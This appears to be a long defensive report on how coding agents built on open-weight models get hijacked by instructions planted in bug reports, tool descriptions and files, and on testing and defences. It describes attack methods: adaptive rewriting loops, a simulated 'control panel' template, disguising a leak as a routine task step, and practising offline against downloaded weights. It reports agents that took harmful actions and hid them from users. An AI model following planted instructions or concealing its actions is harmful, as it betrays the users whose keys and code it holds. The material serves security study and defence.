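The gap between hijacking rates of 37% and 4% is too wide to dismiss, even though some readers will distrust the framing of NIST's announcement because it quotes the Commerce Secretary on American dominance in AI. But the test compared one Chinese developer with two American ones, and the announcement gives no separate hijacking rate for gpt-oss. That rate might have helped to separate the effect of openness from the effect of DeepSeek's training.

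A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan covered more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario started with a conversation in which an agent was about to act on an outside document, and the participant wrote the planted part of the document. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

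Participants' attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, at 8.5%. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking was 4.8%. Gemini's rate was raised considerably by scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Kimi can't read images, so it wasn't tested on them. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

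The paper's authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the Claude and GPT models did best. But the competition's website hid the models' names from participants, so they couldn't knowingly go easier on one company's models.

Across all models, attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, about half the rate for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, may resemble the models' safety training. For the invoicing firm, the lower rate is only mildly reassuring, because a hijacked coding agent can run commands.

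After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, leaving out the image-based ones for models that can't read images. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% against Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the competition's because the replay used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

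Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. A firm that uses a weaker model therefore has to consider attacks developed against stronger ones.

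In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, with six models. They then repeated the tests with an added layer that checked each tool call against a set of rules and held risky calls for a person's approval.

| Model | Weights | Blocked without the layer | Got through | Of those, stopped by the layer |
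|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 39 (83%) | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | Closed | 32 (68%) | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 23 (49%) | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 13 (28%) | 34 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 11 (23%) | 36 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 8 (17%) | 39 | 1 |

Qwen3 Max's second place is no evidence for the Qwen models that the invoicing firm could download. Alibaba offers Max only as a service.

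The layer stopped half of the attacks that got past Claude but only one of the 39 that got past DeepSeek, where the firm would need it most. Shan and colleagues suggest that models with moderate resistance benefit most. That doesn't explain much, because the same rules should catch the same command whichever model issues it. The models may have worded their commands differently, or the results may have varied from run to run.

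Only one of the 47 scenarios truly tests planted text. In it, the agent had to summarise a file that contained instructions to send out the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords. Claude and Qwen3 Max refused with and without the layer, GPT's behaviour varied, and Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instructions both times. Most of the other scenarios are direct requests from the user, such as reading a system log or running a command as administrator. The range from 17% to 83% therefore mostly reflects how readily each model obeys questionable orders from its own user.

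### Why the rankings can change

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ranking depends on where the planted text appears. The study used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with simulated tools. The researchers gave 13 models identical planted text, once in a tool's output and once in the tool's description.

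Thirty-five of the 78 possible pairs of models (45%) changed order. Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted instruction 8.8% of the time when it was in tool output and 74.6% when it was in a tool description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. These two models are extreme cases, and for the median model, testing tool output alone understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. But a firm can't know in advance whether its model is the median one, so if its agent uses outside tools, it needs to test the tool descriptions as well as the bug reports.

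The risk also depends on the harness. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack cases, not all of them involving planted text, on six related agent products, two of which used Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread to other machines on the network succeeded 8% of the time in the original OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw, Moonshot's hosted version. The researchers attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more extensive tools and more permissive settings. Buyers therefore can't assume that a score for Kimi K2.5 in one harness will hold in another.

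### Newer models and adaptive attacks

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks that developers have had time to train against, but an adaptive attacker studies each failure and tries again. CAISI demonstrated the difference in January 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well on AgentDojo. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time.

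Damianakis and Psounis automated this process with a system called AutoPI. One model writes a planted instruction for each of 132 techniques. The target agent runs with the instruction in place, and the benchmark checks whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, a judge model explains why and the attacking model writes another version. In a second mode, AutoPI starts with the benchmark's fixed attack and keeps rewriting it.

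The researchers tested AutoPI on AgentDojo against the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 5.5. They also ran other adaptive attackers, including PIMiner, which uses a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, a model trained to write attacks. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
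| Benchmark's fixed attack, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, every technique, up to 529 attempts | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner, 32 attempts on Qwen, 50 to 200 on Haiku | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack, up to 601 attempts | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill, 41 attempts on Qwen, 100 on Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Qwen looks about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku on the fixed attack, but the ratio is 16 with Climbing the Hill. A firm that compared the two models by their fixed-attack scores would badly underestimate the added risk of choosing Qwen.

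The Haiku figures come from 97 scenarios, so 4.1% and 6.2% represent four and six successful attacks. Qwen was tested on about 950 scenarios. Haiku's small sample can't explain the gap between 84% and 5%, though. The test conditions favored the attacker, because the attacking model was given the user's task and told after every attempt whether it had worked.

An attack with a high success rate can still miss many of a model's weaknesses. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep, but its successes used only 21 of the taxonomy's 34 broader techniques, while the sweep's used 31. One of the sweep's successes was an instruction in French. A firm that blocks only the techniques used in its test may remain vulnerable to the others.

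Some newer open-weight models do better than Qwen3.6-35B's results might suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers as an office agent and planted text in emails, calendar events and documents. From 31 public attacks, it picked the most successful one for each combination of model, task and route, then tested those on new scenarios. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one attacker task and one route, so the ranking is tentative.

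Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* reports on DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models, in DeepSeek's own open-source harness. The lab ran 14,560 tests using 13 attack methods and 16 kinds of content, such as web pages, code comments and skills (reusable instructions that users add to an agent). Between 5.3% and 5.6% of attacks succeeded fully, depending on whether a language model or fixed rules judged the result.

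That average combines attacks with very different success rates. The language-model judge counted 35.7% of attacks as successful when the attacker only wanted the model to write something, but the rate was 2.5% when the attack required a harmful tool call. Presenting the instruction as the last step of a finished task worked about three times as often as stating it plainly. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked when the lab supplied the content as text, but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when the agent opened it as a file. The test also previewed the lab's own testing product. DeepSeek describes the harness as a developer preview, so later versions may behave differently.

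New models can arrive faster than such tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 can attack other systems, but not how easily others can hijack it. A firm that wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 may find no independent hijacking results for that exact version. Results for an earlier version are a weak substitute, because the risk can change a lot between versions. In the Gray Swan replays, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% worked on its predecessor.

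### Openness, training or size

Open-weight models tend to be more vulnerable, though publishing a model's weights doesn't in itself change how it responds to planted text. They and Amazon's Nova models were generally the most vulnerable in the Gray Swan replays, and even GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than its closed American rivals. But the results for open and closed models overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted file's instructions in OpenClaw, as Kimi and DeepSeek did.

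Some of the gap comes from software around the model. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' system-level safeguards switched on, and tested GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run if a firm hosted it and added no safeguards. This comparison is fair for a firm choosing between the two, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

Training probably explains more. Dziemian and colleagues found that the link between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack was too weak to rule out chance, and concluded that the model family and its training matter more. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro fits this view, since both models are closed and come from the same company. GLM-5.2's results suggest that an open-weight publisher can make progress too, although CAISI doesn't identify what caused it.

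There is less evidence on whether a model's size affects how easily it is hijacked. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were harder to hijack, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku, but Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. More than half of the replayed attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, even though it has 235 billion parameters. None of these experiments changed a model's size while keeping its training the same.

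Openness does give the attacker one clear advantage, because he can practise in private. Someone who guesses that the invoicing firm runs a Qwen model in OpenCode can download both and rewrite his bug report until it works. No provider sees the failures or closes his account, and the firm sees only the final version. Practice is also quick. An AutoPI attempt against Qwen3.6-35B took about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so 529 attempts would take about five minutes. Attempts against a coding agent would take longer, but probably not long enough to discourage anyone. An attacker can practise against a closed model too, but only through the provider's service.

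### Testing the firm's own agent

The invoicing firm can't rely on anyone else's figures for its own combination of model, harness and tools, but it can measure the risk itself. It starts with a copy of the real setup, using the same model file, chat template, serving software, harness version, tools and permission settings. The copy runs on a disposable virtual machine with fake login keys. Its network connection records outgoing requests without delivering them.

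The firm then decides what it most wants to prevent. For a coding agent, that might be leaking a key, installing an outside package, pushing code to the wrong place or editing AGENTS.md. The firm should report each outcome separately, as CAISI recommends. In one CAISI test, the average success rate was 57% across five attacker tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average alone doesn't show that the malicious script was among the attacks that often worked.

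The developer takes ordinary issues from the tracker and plants instructions wherever an outsider could write: the title, the body, a comment, an attached log, or the README of a dependency. If the agent uses outside tools, she plants instructions in their descriptions too. Public attacks are a reasonable start. Gray Swan has released its test software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, and the code for AutoPI is public.

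Next she makes the attacks adaptive. After each failure, she reads the record of what the agent did, rewrites the planted text or has another model rewrite it, and tries again. She should set a limit on attempts in advance and report it with the result, because no successes in 500 attempts is much stronger evidence than no successes in five. She should also develop the attacks on one set of issues and measure them on another, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a few bug reports.

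She judges success by what happened on the test machine, such as whether a made-up key appeared in an outgoing request or a file unrelated to the bug changed. The agent's own summary is poor evidence because the attacker can tell the agent to leave things out. A failed attack can also look successful, since an agent may repeat a planted sentence without acting on it, as the Tencent results suggest. Partial results are worth recording too. If a sandbox or policy monitor stops a harmful command, the protection worked but the model still followed the planted text.

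Finally, she runs the same issues without any planted text and counts how many bugs the agent fixes. This helps her tell whether a good security score only reflects broken tool calls, as with the faulty Kimi template. Like the firm's earlier checks, the test needs repeating after any change to the setup.

### What a success rate means

Suppose the firm runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the firm can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

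Even a low success rate per attempt creates a high risk over many attempts. If each hostile report independently has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At a rate of 1%, which the clean test can barely exclude, it would be about 87%.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If the developer runs one planted instruction 300 times, she learns little about how others would fare. When CAISI repeated its five attacker tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, practically all the tasks would have succeeded at least once, so some evidently failed repeatedly. The invoicing firm would learn far more from 300 different instructions spread over many bug reports than from 300 repeats of one.

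The 0.5% in the second calculation is also the competition's rate for Claude Opus 4.5. But the firm shouldn't use competition rates as the chance that any given document will hijack its agent, because most bug reports contain no attack. If the firm receives 2,000 reports a year and ten are hostile, a 0.5% chance of a hijacking from each hostile report gives about a 5% chance of at least one that year.

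A competition's success rate can be higher or lower than the chance that a single hostile document works. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger on the issue tracker would usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the rates also count every failed draft, and an attacker who practises on his own copy of the model posts only the draft that worked. When the organisers replayed successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again, even for the Claude and GPT families. The chance of success for a bug report tested this way could therefore be closer to one in two than one in 200.

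## Making the model itself harder to hijack

If the invoicing firm finds in testing that planted text hijacks its agent too often, it can try to fix the model. A customer of a closed model can reword the prompt, filter what the model reads, or use a retraining service if the provider sells one. A firm that holds the weights can do all of that and also train the model against planted instructions by any method it likes. But an attacker can download the same weights and look for ways around the training.

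### Marking and repeating trusted instructions

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. In the simplest form of spotlighting, the harness puts every tool result between a pair of unusual symbols, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. With sandwiching, the harness repeats the original task after every tool result, so the model would read the stranger's bug report and then the developer's request again.

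How well these defences work depends heavily on the model. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the AgentDojo benchmark. With Google's Gemma 4 12B, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time without a defence, 34.1% with sandwiching and 43.9% with spotlighting. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, spotlighting cut the rate from 5.8% to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. Sandwiching can also interfere with ordinary work. In a test of multi-step tool use without attacks, it lowered Gemma's task success rate from 57% to 33%.

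Those attacks were fixed, but *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a strong adaptive attack on AgentDojo that assumes full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended agent, 99% against spotlighting and 95% against sandwiching. The firm loses little by trying either defence, but a determined attacker will probably get past both.

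### Filtering what the model reads

A filter checks incoming text before the model sees it. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, labels each tool result as safe or suspicious. In the RAISED tests, the harness replaced every suspicious result with a note that the data had been omitted. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. At the invoicing firm, the agent can't fix a bug if the filter has removed the bug report. A vandal could disable the agent by adding a suspicious sentence to every open issue.

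DataFilter is a retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model that tries to remove only the planted instructions from incoming text. It reads the text together with the developer's request and returns the text without any instructions that don't belong to the task. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples. They added a planted instruction to some copies for the filter to delete, and left others clean so that it would learn to return harmless text unchanged.

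The filter needs the request as input. An early version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that resembled an instruction. For example, it would delete the steps to reproduce a fault from a bug report.

With DataFilter in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each of AgentDojo's four fixed attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The researchers estimate that the filter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. But the strong adaptive attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 94% against PromptGuard. Some of the successful texts posed as a necessary step of the user's task, as the tax-rate report does with its diagnostic package. DataFilter's weights are also public, so an attacker can practise on the filter and the model together.

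### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a way to retrain the model on pairs of good and bad answers, whereas prompts and filters leave it unchanged. For example, a user might ask for a recipe for the dish named in an attached text. The text contains the word "omelette", followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is a history of yoga.

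Training widens the following margin between the two:

log [p(good) / p₀(good)] − log [p(bad) / p₀(bad)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. Both models read the text with the yoga question in it. Comparing p with p₀ is meant to stop the model from changing so much that it loses other skills.

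The first version made agents much worse at completing tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that the planted question had always come last in the training examples, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its prompt. In an agent's prompt, that instruction can be the user's own request.

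Meta-SecAlign puts the planted text at the beginning in about half of the examples and uses answers written by the model itself. With these changes, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% with no defence to 1.9%. The share of tasks completed rose to 84.5%, although the researchers say this rise is specific to the Llama model they used.

The method also depends on the chat template, because it adds a separate role for untrusted text and trains the model to distrust whatever appears there. If the firm installed such a model but its harness kept sending bug reports in the ordinary tool role, much of the training might have no effect.

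### Training a model to match itself

Some models trained to resist planted text also become reluctant to follow legitimate directions. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, an agent has to change a password, and a tool emails it a verification code. The original model reads the code and finishes the job, but the retrained one stops and asks the user for it. Coding agents often need to follow such directions, for example when a failed test prints the command that would repair the setup.

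RAISED, published in October 2026, tries to avoid this through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy invents small tasks with working tools. Many of these tasks require it to act on something a tool returns. The copy solves the tasks, and software checks the solutions. The researchers collected 10,000 solved tasks for each model. In a separate step, the same model writes instructions to plant in some of the tool results.

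The frozen copy then acts as the teacher. It reads only the clean tool results and, at each point in a solution, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student reads the same history, with planted instructions added in about half of the cases. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, Σ q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives a 90% probability to opening a certain file next, the student is trained to give the same probability, even when its history contains a planted instruction to email the file to a stranger.

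The researchers tested three open-weight models on AgentDojo before and after this training.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% → 1.0% | 84.5% → 83.5% | 64.0% → 80.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 11.7% → 0.5% | 48.5% → 50.2% | 39.9% → 46.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% → 0.9% | 88.7% → 87.3% | 80.0% → 84.1% |

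Gemma completes slightly fewer tasks as a result. On AgentDojo, it loses about one of the 97 ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark that includes GitHub tasks and legitimate instructions from third parties, its completion rate fell from 61.7% to 60.0%. A version of the Meta-SecAlign recipe provided about the same security but reduced the completion rate to 45.6%.

Preference training can do worse damage if it goes on too long. Doubling the training steps for Nemotron lowered AgentDojo attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's solve rate on one benchmark of short Python problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A firm that looked only at the attack results would have chosen the version trained for longer for its coding agent.

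The case for RAISED is weaker for a firm that runs Qwen3.8-27B, because spotlighting alone achieved the same 0.9% on AgentDojo, with a slightly higher completion rate and no training.

These findings all come from fixed attacks placed in tool results, so they don't cover attacks in tool descriptions, which easily hijacked some models in earlier tests. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but in most of their setups it never succeeded even once, so it had no success to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness and say the question is open.

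### How trained models fare against adaptive attacks

Other researchers did get adaptive attacks to work on retrained models. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each defended version of Qwen3.6-27B. In a test with ordinary text requests, attacks succeeded on 97.9% of examples with the original model, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with the researchers' own method, SecOPD. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign had been almost equal, at 4.7% and 5.5%. Like RAISED, SecOPD compares the model token by token with a copy that reads the clean text, but it uses answers the model itself writes during training.

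*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to p₀ in the formula above. The original model readily answers the yoga question, so keeping the new model close to it preserves some of that readiness. SecPO instead calculates p₀ from the text without the planted question. It also trains on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of up to 240 attempts for each example. An adaptive attacker given 800 attempts per AgentDojo scenario succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios against a SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version. The researchers report that the SecPO version's result matches that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5.

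These are the best results so far for defended open-weight models, but SecAlign's first results looked even better. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), those results came mainly from tests with a single planted instruction telling the model to print "Hacked". SecOPD and SecPO are only months old and come from the Berkeley research group that helped develop SecAlign. Independent researchers may still find more effective attacks.

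### What the weights give an attacker

An attacker with the weights can test bug reports one after another in private. They can also measure how each change in wording affects the probability of the tool call they want, and use software to search for wording that raises it. The search runs offline, so rate limits don't apply.

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use access to the weights of SecAlign models. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for these models, but the new attacks succeeded 57% of the time against a Llama 3 model and 75% against a Mistral model. Meta-SecAlign's developers ran a similar test on their own models and report attack success rates of 20.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 47.1% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rates for the undefended models were 87.0% and 98.1%, so the training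 helped, but far less than the results on fixed attacks would suggest.

The headline figures for SecPO exclude attackers who use the model's weights to build their attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues argue that these attacks tend to be unreadable, so a simple filter for strange text can catch them. That is plausible for emails, but bug reports are full of hashes, stack traces and memory dumps, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacks might also block many legitimate reports.

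Fine-tuning a model privately doesn't fully protect it either. In *One Leak Away* (2025), attacks prepared on a public Llama 2 model still worked on privately fine-tuned descendants about 70% of the time. These were jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's safeguards, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, if the invoicing firm fine-tunes a Qwen model and keeps the result private, it should assume that attacks developed on the public version may also work on its own.

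Access to the weights also helps defenders. Pandya and colleagues were able to expose SecAlign's weakness because they could examine the models. They left out OpenAI's comparable training method because its implementation is closed, so customers who rely on it have no equivalent outside test to consult. Organizations that deploy an open-weight model can learn of a weakness from published research and retrain the model without waiting for its publisher.

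### A defended agent that still leaked

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim put SecAlign into a tool-using agent. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted address. Its tools recorded calls without sending anything. Rahman and Kim tested each attack with a clean page and a poisoned page, and counted a success only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

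The researchers began with ten openly worded kinds of attack, then reworded one of them in several ways so that the leak looked like a routine technical step. GPT-4o never leaked the secret under the open attacks, but leaked it in 40% of trials with the reworded versions and in every trial with the two most effective wordings. The reworded versions also succeeded more often than the open attacks against four of the other five models. When the researchers removed the rule about the secret, the leak rate barely changed. They conclude that the model had treated the planted step as part of its task, and that the attack had not overcome a refusal.

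They then gave the reworded attacks to a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the web page in the role reserved for untrusted text. It leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model, so the training fell far short of stopping these attacks. The higher rate doesn't show that SecAlign made the model more vulnerable, because each figure comes from one run, and an identical GPT-4o setup elsewhere in the study leaked 51 times out of 160 in one run and 64 in another.

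To check that they had installed SecAlign correctly, Rahman and Kim gave it an instruction to print "Hacked". The undefended model complied 20 times out of 20 and SecAlign never did. This rules out a faulty installation, but it was probably the easiest test SecAlign could have faced, because its early reputation was based on the same instruction. SecAlign was also trained on ordinary text requests, not on tool use. The study didn't include Meta-SecAlign, RAISED or SecPO, and the 32.5% is weak evidence of how they would perform.

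The paper also challenges the view that bigger models are safer. Openly worded attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, 10.0% against GPT-4o mini and never against GPT-4o. Reworded attacks succeeded 62.5%, 62.5% and 40.0% of the time against the same three models, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the lowest rate of all, 27.5%. This is good evidence that obvious attacks make capable models look safer than they are. The evidence about size is weak because the six models tested differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no series of models that differed only in size. All six are also old by now.

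### What other fine-tuning does to resistance

The invoicing firm might also want to fine-tune its model, for example to teach it the firm's coding style. *TamperBench* (2026) found that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards with little effect on its abilities. This makes the damage easy to miss. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites similar findings, including one that a Llama 2 model became less safe after training on school mathematics problems.

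Both papers are about a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Resistance to planted text is a different behaviour, and it is not known how much of it survives ordinary fine-tuning. This resistance also comes from training, and later training can overwrite it, so the firm shouldn't assume it will last.

Fine-tuning can also activate behaviour that someone has hidden in the weights. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a tampered Llama 3.1 8B model that its makers fine-tuned on two harmless datasets. With Wikipedia text, the hidden behaviour appeared in more than 70% of tests within 100 training steps and persisted. With programming examples, it appeared in at most 14% of tests and then disappeared. This result is mildly reassuring for a firm that fine-tunes on code, but it comes from one model and one programming dataset. The firm still has to repeat its checks for hidden behaviour after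 fine-tuning, even if the model passed them before.

The developer should also repeat the hijacking test with the same bug reports, settings and limit on attempts. The old attacks were tuned to the old model, so she should develop new ones from scratch as well. She should run both versions of the model several times, since identical setups can give quite different results. When she counts the bugs fixed, she should include some issues that require the agent to follow a legitimate direction, such as a command named in a test log. A short programming test would catch the kind of damage seen in Nemotron.

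If the firm wants a model that follows its coding style and is harder to hijack, it makes sense to do the security training last. RAISED suits this order because its teacher can be the firm's own fine-tuned model. For the same reason, RAISED would also preserve that model's mistakes, and probably any behaviour an earlier uploader had planted.

### When retraining is worth it

The firm should start by comparing a few models in its own harness, switching on spotlighting and trying a filter, because these steps take little work, and it should measure the effect of each change. Retraining is worth considering if adaptive attacks still succeed often, no better model fits the firm's hardware, and the firm expects to keep its current model for a while, since it would have to repeat the work for each new base model.

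Suppose an agent receives ten hostile bug reports a year, each with a 5% chance of hijacking it. The chance of at least one hijacking that year is about 40%. Retraining the model to cut the 5% to 1% would lower the yearly chance to about 10%, which could justify a few weeks of work. Going from 1% to 0.5% would only lower the yearly chance from about 10% to 5%, and a small firm could probably spend the time better elsewhere.

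A firm of a dozen people should first test a model that someone else has already hardened against hijacking. The SecOPD and SecPO versions of Qwen3.6-27B are public, and they need the same checks as any other third-party upload. If the firm has fine-tuned its own model, it can harden that model with the published RAISED code instead. Either way, it should keep the new model only if adaptive attacks succeed clearly less often and the agent still fixes as many bugs.

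Even then, retraining can't be the only barrier. If ten attackers a year each had an 8.8% chance of success, SecPO's rate after 800 attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding that year would be about 60%. One success could be enough to copy the firm's login keys. The firm should therefore design the barriers outside the model on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and it shouldn't loosen them because a retrained model did well in a test.

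## Limiting what the agent can reach

Suppose the tax-rate report has worked, and the invoicing firm's agent is trying to install the stranger's package. The damage depends on what the agent can reach. If it can't connect to the package site and its machine holds no login keys, the attack fails even though the model followed the instructions. The firm can judge any permission by asking whether it would still be safe if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted.

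Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. Agents need this limit because of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its permissions on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

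*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes a hijacked agent as a confused deputy, because it has the user's authority while an attacker's text steers it. An attacker who can't push code to the firm's repository can get an agent running under a developer's login to do it. The firm therefore has to give the agent fewer rights than the developer has.

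### What harnesses allow by default

Several harnesses that accept open-weight models start with broad permissions. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the host machine without prompts, because the product is meant as a personal assistant for one trusted user. For coding agents, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a stricter setting than the default.

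OpenCode has become more permissive. According to its earlier documentation, the agent had to ask before accessing folders outside the project and couldn't read .env files at all.

Qwen Code, the terminal agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, is more cautious and asks before every file edit and shell command unless the user changes the mode, according to its *Approval Mode*, which covers version 0.17.0. Mistral's Vibe edits files on its own but asks before it runs commands. Cline's *Auto Approve* recommends letting the agent read project files and leaving everything else off until there is a specific reason to allow it.

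| Harness | Shell commands | File edits | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Run without asking | Allowed; most file tools can leave the workspace | Optional sandbox is off |
| OpenCode | Run without asking | Allowed, even outside the project | Asks before reading .env files |
| Mistral Vibe | Asks | Allowed | Asks for other sensitive tools too |
| Qwen Code | Asks | Asks | Optional sandbox is off |
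| Cline (recommended setup) | Asks | Asks | If the user pre-approves "safe" commands, the model decides which are safe |

Cline's labels fail the test above because a hijacked model can mark its own command as safe. Permission prompts also give only partial protection, because once the developer clicks "allow" in Qwen Code, the command runs with all her access.

According to its security guidance, OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This position is defensible because a harness maker can't repair the model, but it leaves the deployer to build those barriers.

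### A separate account and a sandbox

The easiest barrier to set up is a separate user account without the developer's files and saved logins. For an agent shared by a company team, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile. It also advises against signing in there with personal accounts or a personal password manager. Separating the agent in these ways takes some setup but hardly affects its work.

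A sandbox limits the files, programs and network that the agent's processes can reach, but products use the word for different things. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's own file tools run outside it, as do hooks (scripts the harness runs at set moments) and MCP servers (programs that supply extra tools). On native Windows, shell commands also run without a sandbox.

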